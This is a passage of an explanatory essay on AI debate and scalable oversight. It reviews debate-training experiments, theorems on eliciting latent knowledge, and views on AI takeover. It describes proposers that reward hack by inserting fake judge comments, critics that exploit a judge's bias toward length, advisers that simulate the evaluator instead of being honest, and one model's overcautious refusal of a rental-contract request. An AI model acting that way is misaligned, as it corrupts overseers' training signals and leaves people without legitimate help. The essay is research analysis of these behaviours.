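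This is compatible with the finding that debate helps most when the critic is much more capable than the judge. When the gap is wide, the judge can learn more from a critic, but a dishonest adviser also has more ways to mislead the judge. As the gap widens, debate's advantage over consultancy can therefore grow while the judge's verdicts become less reliable.

The prediction that skill favors the honest side is also based on debates about questions that a quotation can often settle. With Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, greater skill may help the dishonest side hide the flaw. A dishonest debater has little room for such arguments in reading-comprehension debates, so we can't tell from these debates how often they would succeed in a dispute about a million-step migration.

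## Does training reach the honest equilibrium?

The proofs for debate show which strategies earn the most reward, but a company that trains its advisers doesn't choose their strategies. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction raised its reward on recent examples. It may stop at a dishonest strategy that no small change improves, or never settle because each adviser keeps adapting to the other. The judge usually stays the same, so the advisers have all of training to find its weaknesses.

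Early work trained debaters on stories that the judge couldn't read. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a small Llama model debate copies of itself. They trained it to prefer speeches that made the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the debater's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training, while training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater its answer, so training could improve how the debaters argued but not which answers they chose.

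### Training a proposer against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model supplies the judgments that humans supply in RLHF. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

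The same model played both proposer and critic. The proposer reasoned in private and then wrote a solution, which the critic read before writing a short critique. The judge then decided eight times, independently, whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six favorable verdicts out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

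They compared this with the same training without a critic, and with training that rewarded correct answers directly, an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers. The gain is small, and it comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

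The larger difference appeared after the peak, when the proposer trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The study tracked this by measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the proposer answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the correlation is 0.61. If the proposer then learns tricks that persuade the judge to accept 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its average reward rises to 0.96 and the correlation falls to 0.20. A right answer now earns on average only 0.09 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.60 before, so the proposer gains little reward by solving more problems correctly.

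One trick was to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. Without a critic, the proposer did this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Such tricks seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem.

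With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy leveled off instead of falling. This matters to a company that has no correct answers to check against, because it can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Some of the stability may reflect slower learning, though. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would help separate the two explanations.

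Simpler remedies didn't work. When the judge compared two solutions at a time, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the proposer had to write numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly. Using critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than using no critic. This fits Arcadia Alignment's suggestion that stronger critics might matter only against a proposer that has learned to get past ordinary ones.

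### Critics that exploit the judge

All of these gains depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long critiques. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same research, adds that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, the proposer gets no reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so it can't learn any mathematics from the verdicts.

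The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward from critics that exceeded them. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

Lukassen and colleagues found that several judges from 2026 gave padded answers lower scores, so newer judges may not share this bias. But a critic could find other biases, and a word limit wouldn't counter a bias toward confident language, for example. The limit can also make complex flaws harder to explain. A critic can point out a wrong sum in 100 words, but may not have room to explain why two sensible-looking parts of a migration plan conflict.

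Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to speaking second. The critic can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The critic's instructions made little difference. In most runs they told it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way when simply told to argue against the proposer.

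Brown-Cohen and Kenton think a lying critic isn't necessarily a failure, because the company would use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. Tolerating such a critic is reasonable as long as its attacks hurt wrong answers at least as much as right ones. Suppose the judge would accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones without a critic, and an aggressive critic lowers these figures to 50% and 10%. The judge now rejects half of all right answers, but a right answer is still 40 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the proposer is still rewarded for being right. If the critic lowered both figures to 10%, the proposer would have no reason to be right.

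A proposer can therefore improve while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues report that this happened when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model in a similar debate game. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy, because the Qwen model could already solve most of them and recognize correct solutions. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. On DeepMind's harder problems, the model being trained still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticizing.

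This may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the DeepMind critics also exploited their judge on the harder problems until the word limit stopped them. The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest, since in both, critics helped the proposer learn but also found ways to mislead the judge.

It may also be hard to train a critic to lead the judge to the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. The task may also be hard because the judge rules only on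 the final answer. A flawed solution can still end in the right number, so even a judge that accepts the criticism may have to solve the problem to reach a verdict.

### Weaker judges and deliberate errors

To see how much the judge's own ability mattered, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this weaker judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. Training with the weaker judge, a critic and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

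The extra round helped even though the arguments were often bad. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied in capital letters with its own accusations. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in debate's favor.

They also instructed some proposers to give wrong answers. At first these proposers obeyed, though they sometimes revealed the instruction. One wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, they learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as proposers without it. With the weak judge, this happened even when the critic also had instructions to mislead.

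Rewards can override an instruction to be wrong, which is encouraging, but this effect comes mostly from the rewards rather than from debate. Proposers without a critic also stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, though they then learned to exploit the judge. The researchers describe the test as relatively mild. A model that had acquired dishonest aims during training might be much harder to change than one following a prompt.

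### Learning what the judge will accept

Most theory of debate takes the judge's behavior as known and asks how the debaters should respond. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's behavior. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, and they see one verdict per question but never the correct answers. The aim is to limit the number of rounds in which the proposer's answer is wrong, whether or not the judge notices.

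Their simplest example shows that the debaters' exact objectives matter. Suppose they debate the same question every round: whether the migration will succeed. The proposer gives an answer and cites either the logs or the rehearsal, and the critic replies "yes" or "no". One piece of evidence is decisive. If the proposer cites it, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the critic says; otherwise, the judge adopts the critic's reply. Neither debater knows the right answer or which evidence is decisive. The proposer starts with a random combination of answer and evidence and tries another whenever it loses.

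Suppose the critic wants to minimize its worst-case losses. The worst case is that the proposer starts with the right answer and the decisive evidence, and the critic loses every round whatever it does. By this standard, all of the critic's strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with the proposer. But one time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the useless evidence. If the critic always agrees, the proposer then wins every round and never corrects its answer.

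The critic's regret is the number of rounds it lost minus the number that no reply could have won. A critic that always contradicts the proposer has zero regret. The proposer then loses with every combination except the right answer and the decisive evidence, and finds that combination after an average of 1.5 losses. Lechner and colleagues prove that in general

proposer's mistakes ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret,

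so debaters who both keep their regret low will make few mistakes. Minimizing worst-case losses offers no such guarantee. In practice, training uses average rewards, and a critic with a constant-sum reward would soon discover in this example that contradicting the proposer wins more often than agreeing. The DeepMind critics did learn to stop conceding. The result is therefore mainly a warning about which objective to use in a proof.

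Lechner and colleagues also question whether debaters should compete at all. In another example, competing debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once because they can choose both sides' arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict. But this requires both advisers to want to find the right answer, and debate exists because a company can't assume that. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that misaligned advisers could also cooperate to fool the judge.

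The most worrying result is that a judge's occasional mistakes can greatly increase the debaters' mistakes. In one example, cooperating debaters average fewer than 9 wrong answers with a perfect judge, however long they play. If the judge is expected to err in 20 of 60 rounds, an adversary can arrange the errors so that every strategy averages at least 30 wrong answers, no better than guessing. More generally, if a class of judges takes d mistakes to learn when the verdicts are always right, k bad verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k bad labels cause only about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite presumably made many errors while the proposer still improved. But they show that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low one in the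 adviser.

### Games with too many possible moves

A debater also has far too many possible messages to try them all. If each message is 1,000 bits long, there are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether players can learn good strategies in such a game. A player's regret is the gap between its total reward and what it would have earned by sending the best single message every round. In a zero-sum game, if both players keep their average regret low, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

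Chen and colleagues assume that each player can consult an oracle that finds the best response to the opponent's past play. An exact oracle isn't enough, because earlier work had proved that an efficient learner could still have regret on the order of √N. But if the oracle adds random noise to the scores before choosing, an opponent can no longer predict the choice, and regret over T rounds grows only as

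√(T · ln N).

For 1,000-bit messages, ln N is about 693, so average regret falls to 0.1 after roughly 70,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. That is feasible despite the size of the game. In a small test with GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions, adding noise to both the debaters' wording and the scores they saw helped the judge choose the right answer more often. However, the result was barely significant, and the test involved no training.

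The theorem makes it plausible that the large number of possible arguments isn't an obstacle. But ordinary training doesn't produce a best response to all of an opponent's past play. The guarantee also applies to the players' average behavior over time, while a company normally deploys the final model. Nor does the theorem establish whether the equilibrium answer is correct.

One attempt to train the prover-estimator protocol fell far short of this ideal. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate reading questions, while a stronger model settled the final subclaims. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover often split a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it.

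Guan and Hou call this an incentive–optimization mismatch, meaning that training may be unable to find an equilibrium that is good in theory. They also argue that the problem isn't just scale, but their evidence for this is weak. The prover in the main run barely changed its behavior, so the experiment shows a failure to learn and provides little evidence about where successful training would lead. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and 120 training steps with the largest model took four days.

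### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The sketch assumes a debate protocol that resists obfuscated arguments, and it also needs the following conditions:

| Condition | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exploration: the advisers don't avoid strategies that would earn much more reward | Some, from proposers that abandoned instructions to answer wrongly |
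| Convergence: training brings both advisers close to their best strategies | Some, for one mathematics task with word limits |
| Good human input: the judgments that settle debates have no serious systematic errors | Mixed, and mostly from language-model judges |
| Continued training: the system keeps learning from debates while in use | Little or none |
| Low-stakes use: a few bad actions can't cause a disaster | Depends on how the company uses the system |

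Exploration is a problem because training can reinforce only the answers an adviser tries. If the adviser never gives its best answer to certain questions, it can't be rewarded for doing so. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slow a model's recovery from this kind of underperformance. UK AISI suggests several safeguards, such as training a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee adequate exploration.

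To test for convergence, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer stopped improving consistently after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%, and their strategies didn't appear to cycle. This suggests they had reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes no longer help. UK AISI's argument requires an approximately global equilibrium, in which even a very different strategy wouldn't do much better. Comparing neighboring versions of the same model can't establish that. The proposer's accuracy also leveled off below what training on correct answers achieved.

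UK AISI expects random errors in human input to average out over training and worries mainly about systematic ones. For example, the critics that won by writing at length exploited one consistent bias to make victory almost certain. Lechner and colleagues' bounds suggest that even occasional errors can do disproportionate damage if they fall in the wrong places.

Continued training is meant to keep the system honest when its work differs from its training problems. Kenton and colleagues tested their proposers only on new problems of the same kind, so their results don't show whether this works.

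The last condition depends mostly on engineering. In UK AISI's sketch, the system works in a datacenter with no outside connection, and the company resets the datacenter after each project. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per project, one in a thousand is bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one project. An average project then contains one bad action, which is too few for sabotage. But a system that behaved perfectly on nine projects and took ten bad actions on the tenth would have the same average. The resets are meant to prevent the system from coordinating across projects in this way, although UK AISI notes that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

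## Does rewarding correct verdicts produce honest advisers?

Suppose the judge rules correctly on every training question, and the adviser learns to give the winning answer every time. The company then asks about a migration unlike any in training. No engineer can check the answer, and nobody will score it. The adviser might give the answer an evaluator would accept, even when it knows the evaluator would be wrong. It might give the right answer but choose its supporting facts to serve some other purpose. Or it might have an aim that honest answers helped it achieve during training but no longer do. Sceptics and proponents of debate disagree most about this last possibility.

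### The true answer and the accepted one

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even about facts that the people asking can't observe. One such fact might be whether last night's copy damaged the billing records. Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically. They represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and give the adviser its own model of those links, which may be wrong. A truthful answer is simply a true one, while an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

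P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o),

where o is what the adviser has observed and P is the probability under the adviser's own model.

One example is a football referee who relies on his linesmen to judge offside, and they are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly signal offside and he follows them, his call is honest but untruthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. A second referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he believes somebody has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he disallows it. He is also honest, but he is wrong because he misunderstands his situation, not because he lacks information.

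Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a point for each correct one. A referee who is 99% sure his linesmen are right expects 0.99 points per call from following them and 0.01 from contradicting them, so he does best to say what he believes. A referee who distrusts his linesmen also expects to score most by stating his own best guess, however poor it is. Rewarding correct answers therefore makes honesty the best policy even for an adviser that is badly informed or mistaken.

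Rewarding correct verdicts can produce honest advice even if the evaluator makes mistakes, as long as they are random. Suppose the adviser sees a warning in the logs and thinks the plan has an 80% chance of failing. If the engineer who labels the plans gets one in ten wrong at random, answering "it will fail" matches the label with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.26 for "it will succeed". But suppose the engineer regards this warning as routine and labels nine in ten such plans as sound. Answering "it will succeed" then matches the label with probability 0.9, so the adviser expects more reward for an answer it doesn't believe.

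Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the adviser's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every adviser that performs optimally in all the training situations is a dishonest "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. The Google DeepMind critics that won by writing at length exploited a regular weakness of this kind in their judge.

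Under the theorem's definition, a single dishonest answer, such as a lie about this one warning, makes an adviser dishonest. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often an optimal adviser lies. Its proof also assumes that an adviser's answer affects only the adviser's reward. This excludes forecasts that change events, such as one that persuades the engineers to work through the weekend.

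### How much the impossibility theorem proves

The best-known result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes at all during training. It has four conditions:

- The adviser earns its training reward by matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is right in every training situation.
- There is at least one situation outside training in which the evaluator would be wrong.
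- Training is indifferent between advisers that perform optimally in the training situations. This means that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, which aims at the evaluator's answer, instead of an honest adviser, which aims at the truth. As with the system that learned to judge code from an engineer's labels, the two earn the same reward throughout training. Both are therefore optimal, and training might produce any optimal adviser.

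The title overstates this result. The theorem shows only that this kind of training can't guarantee eliciting latent knowledge, not that doing so is impossible. It also gives no probabilities, so it would hold whether one training run in a million produced a simulator or all but one did.

The conclusion depends mainly on the fourth condition, that training might produce any optimal adviser. It follows almost immediately that training might produce a bad one. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues make the broader claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can produce an honest adviser with certainty. But a strategy that uses only such feedback need not be indifferent between optimal advisers. Training starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps, and it may reliably favor one of two rules that fit the data equally well, perhaps because that rule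 is simpler.

It isn't obvious which rule this tendency would favor. Predicting the engineer's verdict seems harder than predicting whether the migration will work, because it requires a model of the engineer as well as of the database. But a language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe from their writing. The theorem doesn't answer this question, which matters more in practice than whether anyone can be certain.

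Developers may also have evidence beyond the adviser's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback during training. If researchers could tell from the adviser's internal activity that it was predicting the engineer, they could penalize it even when its answer was right.

In other ways, the theorem's assumptions make the developers' task easier. It assumes that they and the adviser divide the world into the same variables, that every question is unambiguous, and that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world. An advanced system might describe a failing database in terms that have no human equivalent, which would make it hard even to define an honest answer. So although the title exaggerates what the theorem proves, the problem may be harder than the theorem assumes.

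The theorem also applies to debate, although debate should make the dangerous situations rarer. If the judge's verdict after a debate determines the reward, the simulator is an adviser that gives whichever answer would win a debate. A critic can reduce the number of questions on which that answer is false, but the theorem still applies if even one remains. Interactive proofs can do better where they exist, because if a verifier is complete and sound against every prover, predicting its verdict is the same as predicting the truth, apart from a tiny chance of error.

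### Choosing which true things the judge learns

An adviser can also win a debate honestly while choosing arguments that influence some other decision. Suppose the migration will succeed, and the adviser could show this by citing either three successful rehearsals or the reliability of the vendor's copying tool. Both arguments are true, and either would win. But a manager who has just heard about the tool may be more inclined to renew the vendor's license.

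A correct verdict usually leaves a debater free to choose which true claims to make, how to present them and in what order. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show, using a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate, that a debater can exploit this freedom to pursue a second aim while keeping its chance of winning as high as the task requires. A debater that slants its case too far starts to lose, but small slants can add up over a long debate. They also propose an extra check by the opposing debater, which narrows this freedom without removing it and gives the judge more work.

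The opponent has little reason to object to a slant that doesn't affect the verdict, because its reward depends only on winning. But in Milgrom and Roberts's model of competing vendors, a vendor reveals whatever its rival left out because doing so can win it the contract. The company could reward the opponent for pointing out misleading omissions, but the company would need to know which of its other decisions the debate might influence.

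How much this matters depends on who reads the debates. If a company uses debate only to train an adviser and then asks it for a plain answer, perhaps only the judge sees the slanted arguments. They are more dangerous if managers read debates every day and form impressions of vendors, colleagues and future plans. The company could limit this influence by passing on only the verdict, since a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit of information, but the people acting on it would then lose the explanation.

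### Rewards and motives

Economists usually take people's aims as given and arrange rewards so that honesty serves those aims. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to him. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object to the winner. But Friedl and colleagues point out that a company training an AI adviser wants honest answers when no reward will follow, so training has to shape what the adviser pursues. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the adviser's aims as unknown and designing rewards and permissions that work anyway.

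The proof of the impossibility theorem applies to any two aims that call for the same behavior throughout training. For instance, an adviser that wanted to remain in service would answer honestly as long as honest answers kept it in service. No reward based on its answers could distinguish it from an adviser that cared about honesty. If the adviser stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong aim, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

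Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, described a milder failure to generalize in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, he and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it became fairly good at this. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow had learned good behavior for one kind of task and didn't apply it to another, but it had no hidden plan.

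### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI systems far more capable than people would probably destroy humanity. He and Irving debated scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signaled strong disagreement.

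*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay Yudkowsky co-wrote, presents his wider case. It argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if companies build such systems with anything like today's understanding, and they call for an aggressive policy response to prevent it. If they are right, an adviser trained with a perfect judge could answer every training question correctly and still have the wrong goals.

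Irving accepts more of this than his raised hand might suggest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the basic story of instrumental convergence is right, meaning that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and protect themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He thinks of this as little more than planning, which companies train their models to do well. He also sees no strong reason why a model that cheats in small ways would start behaving well once it could do something much worse. He told the interviewer that AI development should slow down now.

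He also rejects an argument for optimism that he and the interviewer attribute to Rohin Shah, a former colleague at DeepMind. The argument is that models won't learn to attempt a takeover because companies mostly train them on tasks that would take a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a takeover to succeed. Irving replies that a plan lasting years can consist of week-long tasks. An adviser that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes during a weekend migration could apply the same skills to each step of a much longer project.

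Irving and Yudkowsky therefore agree that the problem exists and disagree mainly about whether people can solve it. Irving says that the leading companies' mixture of methods "could work", although nobody has a strong argument that it will. He co-founded the research organization Resolution to look for better arguments. Its researchers plan to describe superintelligent systems mathematically and to design small experiments around obstacles that they expect to appear only at higher levels of ability. They could then show a company that one training method fails on a particular obstacle where another succeeds.

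Irving disagrees with optimists inside the companies about how well training generalizes. He recalls that around 2018 Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, expected models trained on good behavior to keep behaving well as they grew more capable. Irving expects a sharp change when systems pass human level, and all the existing data come from before that point. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalize better than Sparrow did. Irving thought this might be true, but said that Claude Fable had recently refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the request for something like a cyberattack. These examples show that training can generalize badly, but not whether it does so less often as models improve, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligent adviser.

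### What debate is meant to fix

Proponents present debate as a partial solution. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving an AI system a good feedback signal for work that people can't do or check themselves. This definition covers the reward but leaves open what the system will pursue. UK AISI likewise describes debate as a way to solve part of the alignment problem. In its safety case, debate and several other conditions together secure outer alignment, meaning that the training reward favors the behavior people want.

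According to Irving, the leading companies combine oversight, close monitoring for bad behavior, and character training, which tries to give a model good values or firm rules. Oversight depends on character training because the models increasingly supervise each other. An earlier, weaker model has to supervise the next one, and the supervisor's flaws may affect what it approves. Irving says existing training methods might be good enough if a perfectly trustworthy superintelligence could go back in time and supervise its predecessors.

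According to this reply, debate alone doesn't determine an adviser's motives. Debate can still help, as two theorems by Friedl and colleagues show. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every optimal adviser is dishonest in some cases. If it makes no such mistakes, an optimal adviser can be either honest or dishonest. Better judgments therefore remove one sure cause of dishonesty, but whether training produces an honest adviser still depends on other influences.

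Even the better training signal isn't assured. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that any scalable oversight method works for a superintelligent model, even in a simplified setting, and that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution. Christiano, who helped invent debate and pose the problem of latent knowledge, expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

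### Observations that would separate the positions

Researchers could measure how often training on correct labels produces an evaluation simulator. They would train many advisers on questions the evaluator always gets right, then test them on questions it would get wrong. They would also need to establish that each adviser knew the true answers, for example by teaching it the relevant facts beforehand, because otherwise a wrong answer might be an honest mistake. Amodei's early optimism would gain support if simulators were rare and became rarer as models improved, and Irving's distrust of generalization would gain support if they were common or became more common. A small study couldn't settle the matter, since even 100 training runs without a simulator would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

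A related test would give an adviser reason to think that its answers will be scored in some cases but not in others, and then compare the answers. If it were honest only when it expected scoring, the reward would have taught it when to be honest without giving it a lasting aim to be honest. Honesty in both cases would be weaker evidence about its aims, because the adviser might suspect a test each time.

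Debate needs to be tested with much longer arguments. Irving says that current models can manage only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Experiments with today's models may therefore miss the obfuscated arguments that stronger debaters could produce. When models can sustain long debates, researchers could give the dishonest side obfuscated arguments and see which protocols still favor the truth. It would be good evidence for Irving's approach if theory and small experiments had predicted which protocols would succeed, but Yudkowsky's pessimism would look better founded if every increase in ability brought an unforeseen obstacle.

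All of these tests take place before superintelligence exists, so we would learn more from a failure than from a success. If an adviser deceives its evaluator at today's level of ability, we have no reason to expect a stronger one to be more honest. An adviser that passes might still become dishonest as it grows stronger, if Irving is right about a sharp shift beyond human level.

Yudkowsky's claim in the debate was also about institutions, so laboratory results alone can't test it. Irving thinks that fewer than ten people could slow AI development down if they all agreed to. If companies found evaluation simulators in their own tests, holding back the models until they had fixed the problem would count against Yudkowsky's claim, and releasing them anyway would support it.
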